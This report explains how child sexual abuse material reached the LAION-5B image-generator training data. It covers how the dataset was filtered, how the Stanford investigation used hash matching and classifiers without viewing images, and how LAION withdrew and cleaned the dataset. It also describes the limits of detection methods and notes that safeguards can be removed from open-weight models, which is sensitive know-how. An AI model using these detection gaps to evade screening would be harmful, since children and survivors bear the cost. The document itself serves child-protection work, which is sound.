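# Child sexual abuse material in image-model training data and the composition problem

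## What is child sexual abuse material, and how does an image generator learn from the web?

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. Text-to-image models, which produce a picture from a written description, have been available to the public since about 2022, and some people use them to make CSAM. These models learn from enormous numbers of captioned pictures that developers gather from the web. In December 2023, a Stanford investigation found links to known CSAM in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train popular image generators. LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, then withdrew it.

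Deleting the abuse images from the training data may not be enough. A model that has learned from lawful adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children might combine the two, even if its training data contained no abuse images. How serious this risk is depends a good deal on how these models learn.

### Why "child pornography" fell out of use

*Terminological Developments in the Criminalization of Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* (Dąbrowska, 2025) recounts that international legal instruments once used "child pornography" almost universally. Terms that name the harm are now replacing it. The objection to the older term is that pornography ordinarily means material that adults agree to make, so adding "child" suggests a variety of the same trade. *Words Matter* (2023), a one-page guide from the child-protection organisation ICMEC Australia, explains that the old terms imply a level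 of consent, which a child can never give.

ECPAT, an international network against child sexual exploitation, makes the same case about "child prostitution" in its *Terminology Guidelines for the Protection of Children from Sexual Exploitation* (2025). Under international law, a child cannot consent to their own exploitation, so a phrase borrowed from commerce shifts some of the blame onto the victim. The UK Parliament accepted this reasoning in 2015, when it replaced both phrases in the Sexual Offences Act with "sexual exploitation of children".

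US federal law still uses the older term "child pornography". The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, which defines the terms for these offences, sets the age limit at eighteen (sixteen until 1984) and applies the term to photographs, films and computer-generated pictures. American prosecutors and British hotlines may therefore use different terms for the same file. However, the US Justice Department treats CSAM as the broader term, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* (2026).

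### Generated images, and lawful adult ones

AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made or altered with a generative model, whether or not it shows a real child. It includes both wholly invented scenes and holiday photographs of real children edited into sexual images.

US law covers images whose production involved a real minor, digital images that an ordinary viewer would take to show an actual minor, and images altered so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaged in sexual conduct. The "ordinary viewer" test excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. British law is broader. It treats a generated image as a photograph if nobody could tell it from one, and it separately prohibits cartoon-style images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the UK hotline that assesses reported images and has illegal ones taken down, explains this in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Some EU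 member states have not yet made AI-generated CSAM a crime.

A generated person has no date of birth, so people can judge only apparent age, meaning how old the person looks. Photographs mostly don't raise this difficulty.

Unlike CSAM, sexual content involving consenting adults is lawful in the United States and most of Europe, though governments regulate it. American producers, for example, must check each performer's date of birth on an identity document and keep a record. Many companies that run image generators still refuse to produce such content, for reasons such as concern for their reputation or the risk that users will make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. A company can drop this policy whenever it likes, but it cannot drop the prohibition on CSAM. In this report, "adult-content unlocking" means letting a model produce lawful sexual content involving adults,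 whether by changing its training data, changing its provider's policy or removing safeguards.

### How a web-scale dataset comes about

An image model needs millions or billions of captioned pictures, too many to caption by hand, so dataset builders take captions from the web. Common Crawl, a non-profit, runs software that visits web pages in bulk and stores their code. In that code, a picture appears as a link, the address from which a browser fetches it, often with "alt text" that describes the picture for people who cannot see it. A dataset builder extracts each link with its alt text and uses the text as a caption. For example, a cycling blog might yield the address of one photograph and the words "red bicycle against a stone wall".

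Much of the scraped data is useless because alt text is often a file name or an advertisement. The builder therefore temporarily downloads each picture, and an automatic filter scores how well it matches its text and discards the poor pairs. Other filters drop very small images or flag ones that look sexual. People check almost none of the data because there is too much of it. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, describes the usual practice as scraping with minimal cleaning and traces the presence of CSAM in training sets to that practice.

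LAION published LAION-5B as an index of about 5.85 billion rows, each with a link to an image, a caption and some measurements. The images stayed on the websites that hosted them, and anyone who wanted to train a model had to download them first. Even specialists tend to describe LAION-5B as if it contained the images. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025), for example, calls it a dataset of 5 billion images.

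The publisher of an index of links may never have stored an illegal picture, but a trainer who downloads the linked images can end up with one on their own disks. Pages change and disappear, so two teams that download from the same index a year apart get different training sets. If the publisher withdraws the index, the copies that trainers have already made remain, as do the models trained on them.

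### How a diffusion model turns words into a picture

Early versions of Stable Diffusion, which learned from LAION data, are diffusion models. Some newer generators work differently but also learn from captioned pictures.

Training begins with one picture and its caption. The software adds random noise to the picture, like the speckle on an untuned television, and a neural network estimates that noise. The error is the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise. The software then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to reduce the error. It repeats this across the whole dataset, with noise ranging from faint speckle to complete static. Over time the weights encode regularities, such as the shape of a bicycle, the look of snow, and which words tend to go together. The weights are not a collection of stored photographs, although a model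 can sometimes reproduce a picture that appeared many times in its training data.

Generation applies the same skill to a picture that does not exist yet. Suppose a user types "a red bicycle in the snow".

1. The text encoder breaks the phrase into small pieces, called tokens, and converts them into lists of numbers in which related meanings lie close together.
2. The denoising network starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time, and at every step the numbers from the text steer what remains towards a red bicycle and snow. Broad layout tends to settle first and fine detail later.
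3. The decoder expands the result into a full-size picture. Many models do the denoising on a compressed version of the image to save computing, and this last step turns that version back into pixels.

An image generator can combine concepts that it learned separately and that never appeared together in its training data. This ability is called compositional generalization. For example, a model that has learned bicycles from photographs of bicycles and glass from photographs of vases may well produce a glass bicycle. Much of the usefulness of image generators comes from this ability. The composition problem is the possibility that a model trained on no CSAM uses the same ability to combine adult sexual content with ordinary images of children.

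One proposed defence is concept filtering, in which the developer removes every training image that shows a chosen concept so that the model does not learn it. Kale and colleagues point out that generating CSAM is illegal in the United States, even for an evaluation. Researchers therefore mostly cannot test such a defence directly, and they experiment instead with a harmless stand-in concept, such as wearing glasses.

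### Open and closed weights

A trained model consists of its weights, and whoever holds them can control it. The provider of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its servers, and users can reach the model only through a service. The provider can therefore screen requests, check each picture before delivering it, suspend accounts, and repair a safeguard soon after it fails.

An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download, run on their own machine and alter. Users can remove the safeguards that the developer included, and no one can recall the copies. Ó Ciardha and colleagues say that no central authority can restrict the model's use after it is downloaded. The choice of training data therefore matters more for open models than for closed ones, because it is one of the few protections that remain after download. Even so, later training can teach a model what its developer left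 out.

### Fingerprints of known images

The main tool for finding CSAM in a large collection is hash matching. A program computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of an image and compares it with the hashes of "known CSAM", meaning images that a hotline or the police have already verified. Nobody has to look at the image during the comparison, which helps protect the wellbeing of staff. This also matters legally, because AI developers generally may not possess CSAM but, as Kale and colleagues explain, may obtain hashes of it from clearing houses such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

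Hashes can be exact or perceptual. An exact hash depends on every bit of the file, so identical files share a hash and false matches almost never happen, but saving the picture in another format produces a completely different hash. A perceptual hash depends on the visible pattern, such as the arrangement of light and dark areas, so a resized or recompressed copy gets a hash close to the original's. The program measures the distance between two perceptual hashes and reports a match if it falls below a threshold.

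Setting that threshold requires judgement. A looser threshold catches more altered copies, which raises the detection rate (the share of target images that the detector flags). It also flags more innocent pictures, which raises the false-alarm rate (the share of other images that the detector wrongly flags). Across 5.85 billion images, a false-alarm rate of one in a million would mean nearly 6,000 wrong flags.

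Neither form of hash matching can find an image that no one has verified, because every entry on the list comes from a picture that a trained person judged illegal. New photographs of abuse and newly generated images therefore have no entry. The IWF adds realistic AI-generated images to its Hash List after its analysts assess them, which helps stop copies from spreading but does not prevent the first appearance. To find unseen material, developers use classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise a type of content, but these make more mistakes than hash matching. If a dataset consists of links, pictures that are no longer available at those links cannot be hashed. A dataset that passes hash matching is therefore free of the known CSAM that the check could reach, but may still contain other CSAM.

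### Who is harmed

Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that much AI-generated CSAM involves real children. Offenders use the likenesses of children they know, child celebrities, and children whose parents posted ordinary photographs online. They also make new images of people whose abuse others recorded years ago, so survivors face new images while hotlines are removing the old ones they have hashed. Ó Ciardha and colleagues are responding to some philosophers' argument that sexual images made without any child may harm no one and might even divert some people from offending.

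Convincing fakes also harm children whom the police have yet to find. Investigators study abuse images for clues to who and where a child is, and each fake takes time from that search. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that its analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they already know the victim it depicts.

The claim that synthetic material leads viewers to commit contact offences has weaker support. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite research in which heavier use of CSAM was associated with more attempts to contact children, but an association cannot show that one caused the other. The use of real children's likenesses, renewed injury to survivors and lost investigative time are enough to establish harm without this claim.

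### How much there is

The IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated still images as CSAM in the first half of 2026, against just over 4,500 in all of 2025, a rise of 40%, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). Most of them depicted girls, and most depicted children aged seven to 13. (The IWF's annual data page puts the 2025 figure at 4,586.)

The choice of base year somewhat exaggerates the trend. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* counts 15,036 images and videos across 2024 and 2025, 8,029 of them from 2025. That leaves about 7,000 for 2024, of which only 13 were videos. The number of still images therefore seems to have fallen in 2025 before rising again, while the number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. The IWF's analysts say that some offenders may have moved from stills to video as open video models spread.

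These figures count what one hotline found and do not measure how much material is in circulation. The IWF says that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. In 2025, AI-generated material still made up only about 1% of the 449,298 images that the IWF recorded as showing child sexual abuse.

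## What did the 2023 investigation find in LAION-5B?

In December 2023, David Thiel reported that 3,226 entries in LAION-5B appeared to point to CSAM. Outside experts had confirmed 1,008 of them. Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that worked on online harms. His was the first systematic search of the dataset for such material. From the start, LAION had tried to keep illegal images out and had admitted that it might fail.

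### How LAION built and filtered the dataset

LAION started with about 50 billion pictures linked in Common Crawl's records. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how roughly 300 small rented machines downloaded the pictures in parallel so that CLIP, an OpenAI model, could compare each one with its alt text. CLIP converts a picture and a piece of text into two lists of numbers and measures how closely the lists align, with 1 being a perfect match. LAION discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26, which removed about 90% of the collection and left just under 6 billion pairs.

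LAION also used CLIP for safety filtering. It gave its fullest account of this for LAION-400M, a smaller English dataset that it released in August 2021. Schuhmann (2021) explained in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* that the software compared each picture with a list of category words and labelled it as sexual, possibly sexual or unlikely to be sexual. It then dropped any sexual or possibly sexual picture whose caption mentioned children or teenagers, or whose content CLIP placed close to such words. LAION therefore removed a picture only if two rough tests flagged it, one for sexual content and one for signs of a minor.

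The first of those tests was weak. Schuhmann's team checked 3,456 entries by hand and found 12 sexual pictures. The software had correctly labelled four of them, a detection rate of one third, and had wrongly labelled 73 harmless pictures as sexual, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. Schuhmann did not consider this a problem, because sexual pictures made up less than 1% of the sample. Twelve pictures are too few for a firm estimate, and the test did not measure how well the software recognised CSAM. But only pictures labelled sexual went on to the check for children, so any sexual picture the software missed was never checked.

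Schuhmann and colleagues trained a new classifier for sexual content for LAION-5B. They devote one sentence to illegal material, stating that they used CLIP to filter it out. They kept other offensive content and tagged it so that researchers could study it and users could decide what to exclude. The classifier tagged about 3% of the images, roughly 175 million, as unsuitable for viewing at work.

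Thiel's main criticism was that LAION seemed to have designed these filters without consulting any child-safety organisation. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that with such help LAION could have removed all the known CSAM while it was assembling the dataset. It probably could not have removed all of it, since hash matching can miss heavily altered copies. But he was right that assembly was the time to check, because LAION was processing every picture and every link it kept was live, so comparing the pictures against hash lists would have reached far more than any later search could. LAION's filters relied partly on words, and Thiel pointed out that people who post abuse images do not caption them with legal terms.

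On the day the news broke, LAION (2023) described its filters as "rigorous" and stressed that it distributed only links. Eight months later, LAION (2024) accepted that links to illegal content had passed its filters and that even the best available filters could not guarantee protection without hash lists from expert organisations.

### What LAION's members had said since 2021

The 2021 announcement included a warning that the dataset was uncurated and unsuitable for real-world products. Schuhmann also wrote that LAION could not guarantee that Common Crawl was free of illegal content and had built the filters for that reason.

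A researcher raised the matter again that year in LAION's public chat on Discord. Richard Vencu, LAION's lead engineer, replied that distributing a link to such an image could itself count as illegal. He added that LAION had tried to remove these links, but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) brought the exchange to wider notice.

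The warnings became stronger when LAION released the larger dataset. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended it for academic use only. In the datasheet appended to *LAION-5B*, they wrote that nobody should put a model into production using the dataset as it stood, because doing so was "neither safe nor responsible."

It is hard to see what effect this was meant to have. LAION released the dataset under a licence allowing commercial use. The datasheet names two companies as sponsors, Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models for other developers, and Stability AI, which was developing Stable Diffusion. Schuhmann and colleagues cite Stable Diffusion, by then public, as evidence that the dataset was useful. Outside review did not stop the release. The University of Washington told the team that the work needed no ethics-board review because the data was public, and the ethics reviewers at NeurIPS,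 the machine-learning conference that published the paper, found no serious issues.

In August 2022, someone reported an entry on Hugging Face whose text seemed to relate to paedophilia. One of LAION-5B's engineers answered in March 2023 that the link was dead and that the team had removed the entry anyway because of its caption. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, later found this exchange and publicly criticised the seven-month delay. Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, responded that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM and had found none.

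That was less reassuring than it sounded, because anyone in the United States who searched the dataset for abuse images risked committing a crime, and anyone who stumbled on one would, according to Thiel, have had to report it. He told Hendrix that people had traded anecdotes about disturbing captions for some time, but nobody had tried to measure the problem.

### How Thiel searched without viewing the images

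Earlier in 2023, Thiel's group and Thorn had published *Generative ML and CSAM*, a report on how people were using open image models to make CSAM. Champandard then told Thiel about a LAION-5B entry whose caption appeared to describe child exploitation.

After an outside tip, the team checked a first sample, which matched no known abuse image. Thiel still wondered how anyone could test such a dataset properly, and work on that question began in about September. The difficulty was partly legal, because most American institutions, including Stanford, may not view CSAM even to verify it. The team therefore needed tools that could assess an image without displaying it, and a partner permitted to view the material.

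Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several methods, each of which covered a gap left by the others:

- Perceptual hash matching found copies of known CSAM. The team used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches and checks each picture itself, so the picture never had to reach Stanford's own machines.
- Similarity search looked for pictures related to the confirmed ones, because the first sample covered only a small part of the dataset. The team ran these new candidates through PhotoDNA as well.
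- A classifier from Thorn looked for abuse images that were on no list. The team ran it in a temporary cloud environment.
- Exact hash matching compared fingerprints that already existed for the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. This worked even for pictures that were no longer online.

Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a child-safety organisation whose staff may lawfully view such material, checked the matches and the classifier's highest-scoring results. They rejected mistakes and marked pictures in which they could not tell whether the person was under 18. Rejecting mistakes was particularly important because the similarity search used the confirmed set to find more images. Thiel explained that if the set had included a photograph of a toaster, the search would have returned images of similar objects.

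Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that the researchers viewed no abuse content. They reported the matches to the US centre, and the Canadian centre confirmed those it could.

The Observatory also noted that the known images came from a wide range of websites, including mainstream social media. Large platforms scan for known CSAM, but Thiel explained that they usually do so when someone uploads a picture. Scanning may therefore have missed pictures uploaded before a platform introduced it or before their hashes were added to the lists. A crawl of the whole web collects these old posts along with the new. Thiel suggested that platforms scan what they already hold.

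### What the two totals count

Both totals count entries in LAION's index. The same picture can appear at many web addresses, so neither total is the number of distinct pictures, let alone the number of children in them.

MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that in one segment of the dataset, PhotoDNA first produced 27 matches and similarity search then led to 88 more. Those 88 were copies of only 43 different images, which appeared about twice each on average and as many as eight times in some cases. If the rest of the dataset was similar, which can't be assumed, the number of distinct images would be about half the number of entries.

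At least one of the investigation's methods marked 3,226 entries as suspected CSAM, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them. LAION's 2024 account describes the 1,008 as links that were live in December 2023 and led to images rated "CSAM" or "likely CSAM", so even the smaller total includes some images judged only likely to be CSAM.

The other 2,218 entries are unconfirmed but may still be abuse material. Experts cannot confirm a picture that has gone offline, and they cannot always determine the age of the person shown. LAION later compared the dataset with its partners' hash lists and matched 2,236 links, which falls between Stanford's two figures.

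Press coverage did not always distinguish between these categories. The Observatory's summary refers to "hundreds" of known images, while most news stories reported more than 1,000. Stanford's repository lists seven revisions of Thiel's report between 21 December 2023 and 23 April 2024, so early articles may be based on wording he later changed.

Both totals are tiny shares of the dataset's 5.85 billion entries. The 1,008 entries make up about 0.000017%, or one in 5.8 million, and the 3,226 suspected entries about 0.000055%, or one in 1.8 million. Thiel counted only what he found in the part he searched, but these percentages are calculated from the whole dataset. They therefore don't measure how common CSAM was in LAION-5B, although they are sometimes quoted as if they did.

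### What the search could miss

Thiel called his total "inherently a significant undercount". About 30% of the links his team checked were already dead. If dead links had led to abuse images as often as live ones did, a search at the time of the original crawl would have found about 43% more (one divided by 0.7). The real loss was probably larger, because hotlines work to have abuse images taken down, while nobody tries to remove most other pictures. Exact hash matching identified abuse images behind some dead links, but only where the file was identical to one on the list.

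A developer who downloaded the images in 2022 would have received some that were no longer online when Thiel looked, and a model may have learned from them.

The second limitation was that hash lists cover only verified images. Thorn's classifier could suggest others, but a person still had to confirm them, which was harder when the subject's age was unclear. Thiel's team found many intimate pictures that had probably been published without the subjects' consent, and an outsider often cannot tell whether such a person is 17 or 19. Thiel considered the presence of these pictures a serious problem whatever the subject's age.

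The third limitation was that the team examined only part of the dataset. Thiel recalled that PhotoDNA accepted about five requests per second by default. At that speed, checking all 5.85 billion entries would take about 37 years. The team therefore focused on hundreds of thousands of images that seemed most likely to be relevant, which it chose using automatic labels of limited accuracy. It would have missed any abuse image that the labels failed to flag and that did not resemble a confirmed one.

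SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) inferred that the dataset probably contained thousands of abuse images beyond those the investigation found. Thiel was more cautious, telling Hendrix that the true number was perhaps 30 to 50% above what his team could analyse, but he added that his gut feeling was two to five times what it had found. The second estimate would mean between about 2,000 and 5,000 entries if applied to the confirmed ones. LAION's later count is near the bottom of that range, though it too depended on lists of known images. Even five times the suspected total would be about 16,000 entries, or fewer than three in every million.

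### Why so small a share mattered

Possessing CSAM is illegal even if it makes up only one in several million entries in a dataset, a proportion that would be negligible for most other kinds of bad data. "You absolutely have CSAM," Thiel told 404 Media, referring to anyone who had downloaded the full set without extraordinary precautions. In the report, he wrote that having a copy populated in late 2023 implied possession of thousands of illegal images. That figure was partly an extrapolation, since experts had confirmed only about 1,000, but possessing even those would be illegal.

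These people's legal obligations were less clear. Thiel observed that the relevant rules were mostly written for platforms or deliberate collectors, not for a laboratory with a thousand abuse images among nearly 6 billion files. The legal status of LAION's list of links was also uncertain, as Vencu had recognised in 2021.

Dan Sexton, chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, told 404 Media that survivors want their images removed from everywhere, including datasets, and that nobody would have expected a machine to learn from images of their abuse. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection thought survivors would be disgusted to hear of it, but probably not surprised after years of watching their images circulate.

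Repetition also makes the percentage misleading, because a picture that appears many times in the training data influences a model more than one that appears once. Thiel was therefore particularly worried about duplicates, which could reinforce the likeness of specific victims. He thought the abuse images probably had some effect on what models could produce, but he did not claim that the effect was large, and its size cannot be determined from his count.

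The find also reflected badly on developers' practices. PhotoDNA was a standard tool, and Thiel's group already ran it routinely on all the social media content it collected. LAION had published the largest open dataset of its kind without an equivalent check, and companies had built products on it. Thiel blamed competition between developers and said that many generative AI projects had been "effectively rushed to market" (Fortune, 2023).

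### Which models learned from LAION data

Schuhmann and colleagues state that Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on subsets of LAION-5B, including one that LAION had selected for high resolution and another for visual appeal. Thiel was most concerned about version 1.5. Anyone could download it and train it further, and by his estimate people had made thousands of other models from it, many designed for explicit content. He recommended that, where possible, hosts stop distributing versions without safety measures.

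Stability AI told 404 Media that another company, Runway, had released version 1.5. It said the Stanford report covered LAION-5B as a whole, whereas it had trained its own models on a filtered subset and then trained them further to reduce remaining problems. It also said the versions on its own service blocked unsafe requests and images.

The second answer has some merit, because Thiel's totals cover the entire index and can't be used to work out how many of the 1,008 confirmed images any particular model was trained on. But datasets can be filtered in many ways, and filtering for resolution or beauty does nothing to exclude abuse. According to Thiel, the early models were trained on a broad cross-section of the dataset, including images that LAION's classifier had tagged as sexual. The third answer is irrelevant to copies that people run at home.

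Google's connection was more distant. Its researchers trained the first version of their text-to-image model, Imagen, on internal data and LAION-400M. When they audited LAION-400M, they found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. They judged the model unfit for public use and held it back, a year and a half before LAION withdrew LAION-400M and LAION-5B. After the Stanford report, Google told 404 Media that it had never released that first version, that Imagen had never used LAION-5B, and that later versions used no LAION data. Thiel's findings don't contradict this.

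Thiel could investigate LAION-5B only because LAION had published its index. Outsiders can't search the training data of developers who collect it from the web themselves and keep it private. Thiel told Hendrix that he suspected other generative models had the same problem to varying degrees, and he worried that critics would use his report as an argument against openness. He wanted companies with closed models to let the public audit their training data too.

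## How was the dataset withdrawn, cleaned and republished?

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published Thiel's report. On 30 August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, without 2,236 links that matched lists of suspected CSAM. The release did not change the copies people had already downloaded or the models they had trained, and Thiel thought the models accounted for most of the harm.

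### The withdrawal

LAION called the withdrawal temporary and said it would republish the datasets once it had made sure they were safe. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION announced that Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, required the material to be deleted immediately. Article 17 gives people the right to have their personal data erased, and a picture of an identifiable child's abuse is personal data about that child.

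The dataset disappeared from LAION's site and from Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse*. LAION later wrote that it had also taken down every derived dataset it knew of and could reach, and had deleted suspect data from its facilities. It urged everyone who used LAION-5B to delete their copies or clean them.

Repairing the index was harder than withdrawing it, because hosts keep datasets like this under version control, which records every change. Deleting a few thousand links would have published a list of exactly those links, and Thiel wasn't sure that releasing such a list would be legal. He told Hendrix that he had at first thought it would be enough to find and remove the bad links. By the end of December he thought the dataset needed a much larger overhaul, for example one that also dropped explicit material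 or pictures of children.

### The dispute over disclosure

LAION complained that it had learned of the report from Bloomberg, not Stanford, one day before publication. It argued that researchers who find a serious security problem should tell the responsible organisation first, so that it can act before the public hears. In its view, Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or even months and had delayed the removal of harmful links by staying silent.

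Stanford does not appear to have publicly answered the complaint LAION set out in its August 2024 announcement. Eight months earlier, Thiel had told Hendrix in an interview that the outsider who first brought the matter to his group had been unable to get anyone to act. He did not say whom that person had approached.

LAION's objection to the late notice has some merit. Private notice is the norm in computer security, where Thiel had spent about ten years as a consultant and researcher. By his own account, the project began in about September, so earlier notice might have spared people who downloaded the images that autumn from some of the abuse material. But the late notice probably did little to help people who might have gone looking for the links after reading the news, because LAION had withdrawn the index before the report came out and the links had been public since 2022.

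The two sides worked together despite the quarrel. Thiel sent LAION information and fingerprints in February 2024 and a longer list in April. When the cleaned dataset appeared, he commended LAION for significant improvements, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

### Cleaning the index without opening a link

LAION could clean the dataset safely because it already had exact hashes of the original pictures. In early 2023, a study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had drawn attention to the risk that someone might slip false pictures into a dataset made of links, since the picture at a web address can change after the dataset's publisher has listed it. In response, LAION computed the hashes so that trainers could check whether a downloaded picture was still the same file.

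A year later LAION compared those stored hashes with lists from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. The two hotlines supplied 16.2 million hashes, mostly of image files and some of web addresses. Thiel supplied another 3,114. Because the method compared only hashes, nobody at LAION had to open a suspect link or see a picture, and it also worked for dead links.

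| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Links matched in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel, Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The three results add up to 2,861, but some links matched more than one list. Without duplicates, there were 2,236 links, or about one in every 2.6 million entries. These included all 1,008 links that Stanford had reported as confirmed.

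Thiel's short list produced more matches than the hotlines' 16.2 million hashes because he had compiled it from pictures in LAION-5B itself, while the hotlines' lists covered material from across the internet. The comparison also used exact hashes, so it missed altered copies of known images.

LAION also removed some lawful material. Hye Jung Han of Human Rights Watch sent it 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm this for only some of them but removed every matching entry to be safe.

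The exercise also led LAION to recommend that anyone who builds a dataset from the public web obtain hash lists from expert organisations before release, which is roughly what Thiel had said LAION should have done. O'Brien and Hadero (2023) reported in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* that Rich Skrenta, the director of Common Crawl, had likewise said it was up to LAION to scan and filter what it took. LAION accepted responsibility for its publications but added that a small non-profit could not clean up the whole web. It was worried that about a thousand links to known material had still worked more than a year after it assembled the dataset, and it called on the police to act faster against the sites hosting it.

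### The two released versions

LAION published two versions of the new index. Both omit the 2,236 matched links and add no new ones.

*Re-LAION-5B research* also leaves out images that LAION's classifier had rated as very probably sexual and whose text contained suspicious words that child-protection organisations had recommended screening for. This removed about 65 million entries, or 1.1% of the original dataset. This version still contains a good deal of adult sexual material.

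*Re-LAION-5B research-safe* also leaves out most of that material. LAION removed about 176 million entries, or 3% of the original, to make it. LAION applies the same stricter rule to any dataset it derives from Re-LAION-5B.

These broad deletions also addressed the problem Thiel had described in December. The vast majority of the deleted entries are harmless or at least lawful, so the deletions do not reveal which links led to abuse images. Owners of older datasets can use the new index to clean their own collections without seeing a list of suspect links.

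LAION says Re-LAION-5B contains 5,526,641,167 pairs, over 300 million fewer than the original 5.85 billion. The stated deletions are too few to account for the difference, and the announcement does not explain it.

Applicants must give their affiliation and agree to use the data for research before they can download either version from Hugging Face. LAION strongly advises against using the data in industry or in finished products. But, as in 2022, it chose a licence that allows commercial use, so the advice is not legally binding.

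### Whether 2,236 is an upper bound

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to potential CSAM that its partners knew of in July 2024, which is nearly right. It also says the figure refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands of such links, but that does not follow from the bound.

The total of 2,236 matched links probably overstates how many still worked. Hotlines try to get known images taken down, so many of the links must have been dead. LAION estimated that 1,228 were dead by subtracting the 1,008 live links Stanford had found from the total. This assumes that Stanford found every live link, but its team searched only part of the dataset and could not confirm everything it suspected.

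The figure of 2,236 is more likely to be too low as a count of abuse images in the original dataset. It excludes images that neither the hotlines nor Stanford had listed. It also excludes any altered copies of listed images, because LAION used exact hashes. The figure is therefore a limit on known files and addresses, not on all copies of known images.

LAION's results suggest how incomplete the lists were. The two hotlines' hashes can account for at most 1,147 of the links (1,129 plus 18), so at least 1,089 came only from Stanford's list. Without Thiel's search of the dataset, the same reasoning would have given an "upper bound" of 1,147, which his results would then have nearly doubled. Some of those 1,089 may be pictures that Stanford only suspected of being abuse images, so they don't prove that the hotlines had missed that many. But they make it hard to treat any such total as an upper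 bound.

LAION says that the lists were current to July 2024, but this is also slightly doubtful because the last hotline delivery in its published log is from 26 March. Re-LAION-5B contains none of the suspect links on those lists, which is a real improvement but does not mean that the dataset is free of CSAM.

### Copies, derived datasets and models

LAION could withdraw only what it controlled. Research groups and companies had already downloaded the index, often with the images, and had made smaller datasets from it. Thiel's report called on them to delete these collections or clean them with help from an intermediary. LAION repeated the request in August 2024 and urged anyone still using the old index to switch to the new one. Nobody knows how many did so, because there is no register of who held copies.

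Ten days after the withdrawal, Thiel told Hendrix that he knew of no models that had been removed as a result, and of no action by the platforms that hosted them. He thought the priorities were reversed, because people were using the models to cause harm and the datasets mattered mainly as the source of the models.

Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said of the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, "We can't take that back." He told O'Brien and Hadero that many people already had the model on their own machines. Thiel proposed that hosts stop offering versions without safeguards, which would at least make them harder for casual users to get.

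Runway left version 1.5 on Hugging Face for another eight months, removing it on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION published the cleaned dataset. A few days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had written to Runway to ask why the model was still available. ABC News quoted Runway as calling the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models and code it no longer maintained. Runway's explanation did not mention child safety. The timing suggests that outside pressure played a part, but Runway has not said so.

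The removal closed the official source but did not affect existing copies. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit that brings together technology companies and civil-society groups, published a case study that November. It stated that models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular means of making AI-generated CSAM in dark-web communities devoted to child sexual abuse. Some of the evidence for this may predate the removal, so it can't show how much difference Runway's decision made, but it supports Richardson's view that the model was already too widespread to recall.

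Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn proposed in 2023 that platforms keep hashes of misused models, as they do for abuse images, so they could recognise a model when someone uploaded it again. She said nobody was doing this at the time. An exact hash would miss any model that someone had trained further.

### Later finds in other training data

In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection announced that NudeNet, like LAION-5B, contained abuse images. NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 pictures that researchers use to train software to detect nudity. It had been available for download since June 2019, and its pictures came from social media, image hosts and pornography sites.

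The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images in NudeNet that the centre knew or suspected to show abuse or other harmful treatment of minors. More than 120 showed victims who were already known. The nearly 680 images make up about one in every thousand in the dataset, a far higher share than in LAION-5B, although the centre's category is broader than CSAM. The centre did not look for material it hadn't seen before, so its total is incomplete for the same reason as LAION-5B's. NudeNet contains the images themselves rather than links, so everyone who downloaded the full original dataset received all of the flagged images.

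The centre sent a removal notice, and the site that distributed NudeNet no longer offers the images. By then, the centre found, more than 250 academic works had cited or used the dataset or a classifier trained on it. In a sample of 50 works, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier or model. The centre now asks research ethics boards to check where training data comes from. The reviewers of LAION-5B had seen little reason to do so.

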